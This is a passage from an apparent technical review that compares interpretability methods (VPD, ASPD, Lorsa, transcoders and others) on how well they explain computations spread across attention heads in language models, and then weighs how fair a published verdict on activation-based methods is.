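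The decomposition found one query, one key and one value part in the first layer. In the second layer it found one query part, one key part and eleven value parts, about five of which were active at the token to copy. This matches the textbook circuit. Christensen and Smith suggest that copying takes several parts because the model has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which it can't do reliably with one direction.

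So parameter decomposition also breaks a copying operation into rank-one pieces, which someone then has to put back together. VPD includes a clustering method for this, but the method groups pieces that matter at the same token position. The query and key pieces of an induction head may never matter at the same position, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge.

The toy model has only one head per layer, so it can't show whether the method finds computations shared between heads. But it shows that a decomposed model can match the original's output without matching its attention patterns. The patterns were almost identical in the second layer (KL divergence 0.002) but differed noticeably in the first (0.385). The difference may come from positions that don't affect the answer, since only the last token counted in training.

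Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They needed 96 parts in total. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from a small number of attention parts. A head with no active query or key parts still moves information, because all its scores are zero and it attends evenly to every position.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) objects that weights can be decomposed in many ways and don't reveal which decomposition the model uses on real text. Its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), therefore ties each weight part to a feature of the residual stream. An encoder like that of an SAE determines which features are active, and each part switches on or off with its feature. ASPD is trained to reconstruct both the activations and the weight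 matrix's own output. VPD is instead trained on the model's final output, which may be a poor guide for a matrix many layers earlier.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four texts on which a part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. For an MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with ASPD and 20% with VPD, the rate expected from guessing. The VPD parts also overlapped much more in the tokens that activated them. They report a clear advantage for ASPD on Qwen-3-8B as well, where they decomposed the output matrix of an attention layer.

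These results raise serious concerns about scaling VPD, but they don't contradict the findings in the small model. In a similar test on that model, Bushnaq and colleagues found VPD parts about as coherent as transcoder features, provided they ignored very low importance values. They also say that three of VPD's settings usually need extensive tuning, so another group's first attempt on a larger model may understate how well the method can work. The larger-model comparison also leaves out the query and key matrices, where the parts for the three attention behaviours were found.

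ASPD also lacks some of what made parameter decomposition attractive. Cao and colleagues tried VPD's losses on weights and ablations, found mixed or negative effects, and left those losses out. Their training objective does not require the parts to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, so decomposing weights and fitting activations are less distinct than their names suggest.

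For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, ASPD recovered parts that match known functions. A part for duplicate names in head 3.0 and an induction part in head 5.5 both feed the S-inhibition mechanism in head 8.6. This decomposition is finer than a circuit made of whole heads because it picks out the weights within a head that perform a particular function. But each of these parts lies in a single head, whereas VPD's query and key parts cover the whole layer.

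## Why activation-based methods struggle with computations spread over heads

None of the methods described so far gives a full account of a computation shared between heads. The table compares the main ones, with parameter decomposition in the last row for contrast.

| Method | Unit | Can a unit span heads? | Explains where attention goes? | Explains what moves? | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
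| Patching and gates on heads | A whole head | No, but gates can select a set of heads | No | Only direct effects on the output | Pythia-12B (patching estimates), Llama-3.1-8B (gates) |
| Gated attention block | A new head | No, it is meant to replace shared heads with separate ones | Has its own patterns | Has its own OV circuits | One layer with four heads |
| Attention output SAE | A direction in the heads' joint output | Yes | No | Yes | Gemma-2B |
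| Multi-token transcoder | A feature with a mixed attention pattern | Yes | No, it borrows the patterns | Yes | An 18-layer transformer |
| Lorsa | A head with one output direction | Yes | Partly | Yes | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Query-key dictionary | A query feature paired with a key feature | Yes | Yes | No | GPT-2 small |
| Feature-pair attribution | A pair of residual stream features in one head | No | Yes, on one prompt | Yes, through the graph's edges | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
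| VPD (weights) | A rank-one part of a weight matrix | Yes | Yes | Yes, in separate parts | 67 million parameters |

Only Lorsa and VPD have units that can span heads and also give some information about both where attention goes and what it moves. However, Lorsa's query-key circuits are hard to read, and VPD's whole-model results come from a very small language model. Feature-pair attribution, the method applied to the largest model, keeps the original heads.

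These gaps have several separate causes. Some come from the arithmetic of attention and would affect any method, while others come from choices researchers could make differently.

### Outputs do not fix the division of labour

Suppose two heads have the same attention pattern $A$ on every text. Together they write

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\,\big(W_{OV}^1 + W_{OV}^2\big)\,x_s$$

so only the sum of their OV matrices matters. One can add a matrix $M$ to the first and subtract it from the second without changing the output at all. Each head has a limited number of dimensions, which restricts $M$, but that still leaves a lot of freedom. If one head copies names and dates and the other copies places, for example, the dates could move to the second head as long as it has room for them.

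A method that fits only the layer's summed output can't detect such a change. This limitation applies to gated blocks, multi-token transcoders trained on the attention output, and Lorsa. The attention output SAEs of Kissane and colleagues are better able to detect it because they reconstruct each head's vector in its own coordinates.

Real heads seldom have exactly the same pattern. If the patterns are $A^1$ and $A^2$, the change to the output is

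$$\sum_{s \le t} \big(A^1_{t,s} - A^2_{t,s}\big)\, M x_s$$

which shrinks as the patterns become more alike. If one head puts 0.60 of its attention on a token and the other puts 0.55 there, that token's term is only a twentieth of $M x_s$. Lorsa leaves about 11% of the variance in a layer's output unexplained, so a small change of this kind could easily disappear in the error.

Heads with exactly the same attention pattern are probably uncommon. He et al. found that Lorsa fitted much worse when it had fewer separate query-key circuits than the original layer had heads. If many heads had duplicate patterns, some of those circuits would have been unnecessary, although a single matching pair could have gone unnoticed.

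The same freedom complicates measurements on the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that previous-token heads read from and write to, partly to find out whether the heads carry redundant information. If two heads have identical attention patterns, one could rearrange their OV matrices so that the heads read almost the same directions or completely separate ones, without changing what the layer computes. So the overlap between their subspaces is informative only to the extent that the heads attend differently.

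Missing the division between heads is a failure only for some questions. If two heads attend alike on every input of interest, one unit with their combined matrix completely explains what they contribute. The exact division is then not worth recovering, even though the weights contain one. It matters if somebody ablates, prunes or compresses one of the heads, or if their attention patterns differ on other inputs. For example, two heads might both attend to the previous token in English prose but differ in computer code. A method trained only on prose could assign the content to the wrong head and then make wrong predictions about code.

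*Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) treats heads as parallel paths that add to the residual stream and puts a gate on each. It suggests a practical criterion: whether the resulting states are interchangeable for the rest of the model, even if they look different at the layer itself. Repeated runs of causal head gating found different sets of heads that were each sufficient for a task, so some behaviours may not be attributable to a single set of heads.

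### Every head has its own softmax

Outputs add up across heads, but contributions to attention scores don't. Suppose a feature pair adds 2 to a token's score, and the only rival token has a score of 0:

| Score before | Score after | Attention before | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

The same contribution shifts attention by 38 percentage points in one head and by less than one point in the other. We therefore learn little about what a pair does from knowing that it adds 2 in both heads.

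Even within one head, the effects of removing feature pairs don't add up. Suppose two pairs contribute 2 and 5 to a token's attention score, and the token gets 0.999 of the attention. Removing the first pair lowers that share by 0.006 and removing the second lowers it by 0.118, but removing both lowers it by 0.499. Most of that drop appears only when both pairs are removed, much as with redundant heads.

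Multi-token transcoders avoid this problem because they take the finished attention patterns as given. Any method that explains attention scores faces it, including weight-based methods. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their interaction strengths are not comparable across heads because each head has its own softmax, so they subtract each head's average strength and divide by its standard deviation. This identifies pairs that are unusually strong for their head, but such a pair may still barely change the attention pattern if the head is saturated.

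The syntax boundary behaviour described by Bushnaq and colleagues may be an example of the gap between attention scores and attention. The query and key parts interact in almost every head, yet most heads attend noticeably only to fairly recent boundaries. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that other query-key pairs may outcompete this one in those heads.

Gradients underestimate effects when the softmax is saturated, as they did in attribution patching, so they are not a reliable shortcut. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution graphs have this weakness. Removing each pair and recomputing the attention patterns gives correct answers, but the explanation then becomes a collection of experiments rather than a short list of contributions.

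### Explanations of attention grow with pairs

Doubling the size of a dictionary for a layer's output doubles the number of things to interpret, but doubling the dictionaries for both queries and keys quadruples the number of pairs. Even VPD's 720 pairs in the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied have 432,000 strengths, one for each pair in each of six heads at each of 100 distances.

A long list of pairs is manageable if few of them matter. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the vast majority of attention scores in this layer seem to involve at least one part that is almost always active. If that part's reading is also steady, the arithmetic is much simpler. Suppose a query part's reading is always about 2. If a key part's reading is 3 and the pair's strength is 1.5, the pair adds about 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 to the score, whatever the current token is. The score is then a sum over key parts,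 so the explanation grows with the number of key parts instead of the number of pairs.

This doesn't help with more selective behaviour, such as choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question, where both the query and the key carry information that matters.

Some connection strengths between features may also be misleading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an argument for this from a 2025 report by Olah and colleagues, who label it low-confidence. The connection between two features is a single number calculated from their directions. Other features that overlap with those directions also contribute to the number, so an apparent connection may be partly interference. The survey presents this as a reason to decompose weights directly, but notes that such a decomposition would still have to separate interference from intended connections.

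### Where information moves and what moves

A head's reason for attending to a token does not limit which information it moves from that token. For example, if a head attends to a token because two names match, but its OV circuit also reads dates, it will move information about dates too.

Several heads can make that connection together because each combines different reasons with different content. In the toy layer with three trigrams and two heads, the answer for the third trigram depends on both heads attending at once and on how their outputs combine. Accurate lists of the reasons and the contents could still omit this dependence.

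Most of the methods produce only one of these lists. A single list can give little information, as the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small show. Cao and colleagues found that an S-inhibition head promotes a signal that suppresses certain names, and that both groups receive this signal as input. The two groups therefore seem to share part of what steers their attention, even though they have opposite effects on the output.

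Jermyn and colleagues compared features learned with and without information about movement. Their results also suggest that the two sides belong together, though the features used for comparison had other disadvantages.

VPD also separates them, because the query, key, value and output parts come from different matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues connect these parts afterwards by calculating how often a key part matters when a given value part does. For the syntax boundary key, they list 17 value parts and some weaker associations. One of the 17, part 946, is also among the four value parts most associated with the keys for "it" and "there". The calculation shows what tends to move when the model attends for a certain reason, but it doesn't assign each piece of content to one reason.

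### What counts as one unit depends on the penalty

Suppose two heads both attend to the previous token, and each copies 64 directions that the other doesn't. The methods would count this arrangement in different ways:

- A gated attention block has two gates open for the same pair of positions, so its penalty treats the arrangement as sharing to be removed.
- The penalty in Anthropic's attention replacement layer favours a single large head.
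- Lorsa needs up to 128 heads, one for each direction, which can share a query-key circuit.
- VPD can use one query part and one key part for both heads, with separate parts for the content.

Different decompositions can reproduce the same output. Whether the result looks like one shared computation, two heads that need separating, or a hundred small units depends on which decomposition the method penalizes least. The same applies to the extra features that single-head transcoders needed.

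Weight-based methods have to make the same kind of choice. VPD limits the rank of its parts and how often they are active. Bushnaq and colleagues describe these limits as proxies for simplicity and say they have no reason to believe the proxies are optimal. They consider finding a general measure of a part's simplicity an open problem.

However, strange results don't always come from the penalty. In the earlier stochastic version of parameter decomposition, parts appeared to split spuriously when the penalty on their importance was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that most of this splitting disappeared once they prevented masks from going below zero, so it was largely due to an implementation detail. The cancelling features in QK diagonalization could have a similarly mundane cause.

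### Matching the output by another route

A transcoder or a replacement layer has a different architecture from the layer it imitates, and is usually much wider. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it can therefore carry out computations that the original architecture couldn't represent. To imitate the layer faithfully, researchers need a fairly clear idea of the computation's form before they choose the replacement. Parameter decomposition requires fewer assumptions about that form, because any combination of its parts is a set of weights that the original network could have had.

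For example, Lorsa's good fit from random starting weights doesn't show that it computes its output the way the original model does. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) starts Lorsa closer to the original model. It divides the Lorsa heads into one group per original head, starts each group in the subspaces that its original head actively uses, and copies that head's query and key weights. With the same training settings, this sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved the reconstruction.

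So at least some of Lorsa's inactive heads were inactive because of an engineering problem. But the new procedure starts every unit inside a single original head. If most units still rely on one head after training, the cause could be the structure of the layer or just the starting point. Anyone who wants to count units spread over several heads would need to compare results from different starting points.

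A decomposition also needs more than the same form as the original. Bushnaq and colleagues give a deliberately bad example with a made-up weight part for each training text, which is perfect on those texts and useless on any other. VPD's removal test rules this out. Sparse dictionaries have no equally natural test, because an inactive feature already contributes nothing, so removing it can't reveal a problem.

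Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the difference in form also makes it harder to edit a model precisely and to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar data. Their editing experiment gives modest support. They changed one MLP part that helps complete emoticons, so that the model would predict "o" after an opening character such as a colon. They compared this edit with low-rank adapters, a common fine-tuning method that adds small matrices to a model. Adapters trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit, but did worse on text in general. With 947 examples, the adapters did better on both. They describe the example as cherry-picked, and it didn't involve attention.

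### Sharing across layers

A unit trained on one layer can contain only that layer's share of a computation. Suppose layer 4 adds 1 to the logits of two answers, X and Y, and layer 10 subtracts 1 from the logit of Y. Together the layers select X. A dictionary for layer 4 would have a unit that raises both logits, and a dictionary for layer 10 would have a unit that lowers Y's, but neither unit would contain the choice of X over Y.

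Jermyn and colleagues trained a two-layer SAE, and their results suggest that real layers share information, though not necessarily a computation. Zhengfu He and colleagues list Lorsa's inability to capture sharing across layers as a limitation, and think a cross-layer version might be feasible.

Such a version would have to distinguish heads that do successive steps of a computation from heads that do parallel parts of the same step. Heads within a layer can't do successive steps, but heads in different layers can, because layer 10, for example, can read what layer 4 wrote. A unit that simply merged the heads would hide this difference.

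Weight-based methods once had an advantage with computations spread over several parts of a network. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the original version of parameter decomposition, whose parts covered the whole network, recovered representations spread across layers in toy models. Each of VPD's parts lies in one matrix, so researchers have to group them afterwards to recover a computation that spans several layers.

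### No known answer to check against

Researchers can test a method on a toy model by comparing the units it finds with the ones they built in. They have no such reference for a trained language model, so if the method finds no computation shared between heads, it may have missed one or there may have been none to find. Luger and colleagues state that attention head superposition has no confirmed example in a real language model, which is compatible with both explanations.

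This also slows down engineering, as it did with Anthropic's attention replacement layer. Bushnaq and colleagues add that one would first have to accept that non-toy networks have "ground truth" mechanisms at all.

The freedom to redistribute OV matrices suggests a partial remedy. A researcher could take a head that is already well understood in a real model and replace it with two heads that have its query and key weights. If $W$ is the old OV matrix, the new heads would get

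$$\tfrac{1}{2}W + M \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}W - M$$

where $M$ uses only directions that the old head already used. The layer's output would stay exactly the same. With a large $M$, each new head would write a lot of information that the other cancels, so either one would be confusing by itself. A good method should report one computation and link it to both heads.

This would test whether a method can find a shared computation in realistic surroundings, though it wouldn't show how often models learn such computations on their own. It also covers only heads with identical attention patterns, so harder tests would need heads with different ones. None of the studies discussed here reports such a test on a language model.

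### Which causes are matters of principle?

Better training can't remove all of these problems, and moving from activations to weights helps with only some of them:

| Cause | Principle or engineering? | Does it affect weight-based methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs don't fix the division between heads | Principle, for methods that fit only the summed output | Mostly not, because the weights record the division |
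| Each head has its own softmax | Principle | Yes |
| Scores depend on pairs | The growth is a matter of principle, but short lists may be possible | Yes, although VPD found few live parts in the layer studied |
| Methods separate where from what | Mostly a design choice | Yes, VPD connects the two afterwards |
| The penalty determines what counts as a unit | Some choice is unavoidable, but better ones may exist | Yes |
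| A replacement can take another route | Principle, though stricter tests would help | Less, because the parts keep the original form |
| Sharing crosses layers | Mostly engineering | Yes, when each part lies in one matrix |
| Nobody knows the correct answer | Principle in trained models, though planted cases would help | Yes |

Using weights helps most clearly with showing how a computation is divided between heads and with the form of the explanation. But knowing the division doesn't identify meaningful parts, because there are many ways to write a matrix as a sum. For most of the other causes, VPD faces much the same difficulty as activation-based methods.

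Ordinary training problems, such as dead units and poor starting values, can also make a method look worse than its underlying idea. The messy results of the attention replacement layer, for example, are weak evidence against wide replacement layers in general.

### How fair is the verdict?

Bushnaq and colleagues write that it has been "difficult to find satisfactory activation-based decomposition methods" for computations spread over heads, but they don't define "satisfactory". They developed a competing method and describe their own decomposition of attention as perhaps the first satisfying one.

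They cite five works in support: the attention output SAEs of Kissane and colleagues, gated attention blocks, Wynroe and Sharkey's query-key dictionaries, and two Anthropic studies, one by Jermyn and colleagues and one by Kamath and colleagues. They don't mention Lorsa there, although its first version had appeared a year earlier.

Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers behind VPD, also co-wrote the work on gated attention blocks and on query-key dictionaries, so this criticism is partly of his own earlier attempts and not only of rivals.

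The five works had different aims, and several addressed only part of the problem. The citations show that nobody had a complete method, but they don't show that researchers had properly tried one and seen it fail.

In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues had no satisfactory decomposition, but they sounded much more optimistic and wrote of "real traction on understanding attention". They had become more confident that superposition exists across heads and layers, and they had a practical tool for studying what information moves and between which tokens. They still called the formation of attention patterns the biggest remaining question, and said that none of the methods they had described by then, except the replacement layer, could answer it even in principle.

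Anthropic's later work doesn't confirm the optimistic view. Kamath and colleagues made progress in explaining why heads attend where they do, but kept the original heads. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues released a tool for investigating individual heads, so these were still useful to study.

Lorsa is the best counterexample to the verdict. Its units can span heads and have their own attention patterns, and He and colleagues applied it to a model more than 100 times the size of the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Someone who mainly wants a catalogue of recognisable attention behaviours could reasonably call Lorsa satisfactory.

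Activation-based methods don't yet adequately explain how the original layer decides where to attend, mainly because of the shared query-key circuits. By this stricter standard, it is fair to say that they struggle with computations spread over heads, but this applies to the methods available so far and doesn't establish a limit on what activations can reveal.

VPD doesn't clearly meet the same standard either, since its most widely distributed behaviours may not be single computations. A direct comparison would require applying VPD, Lorsa and a multi-token transcoder to the same model, ideally one with a few planted computations whose division between heads is known.
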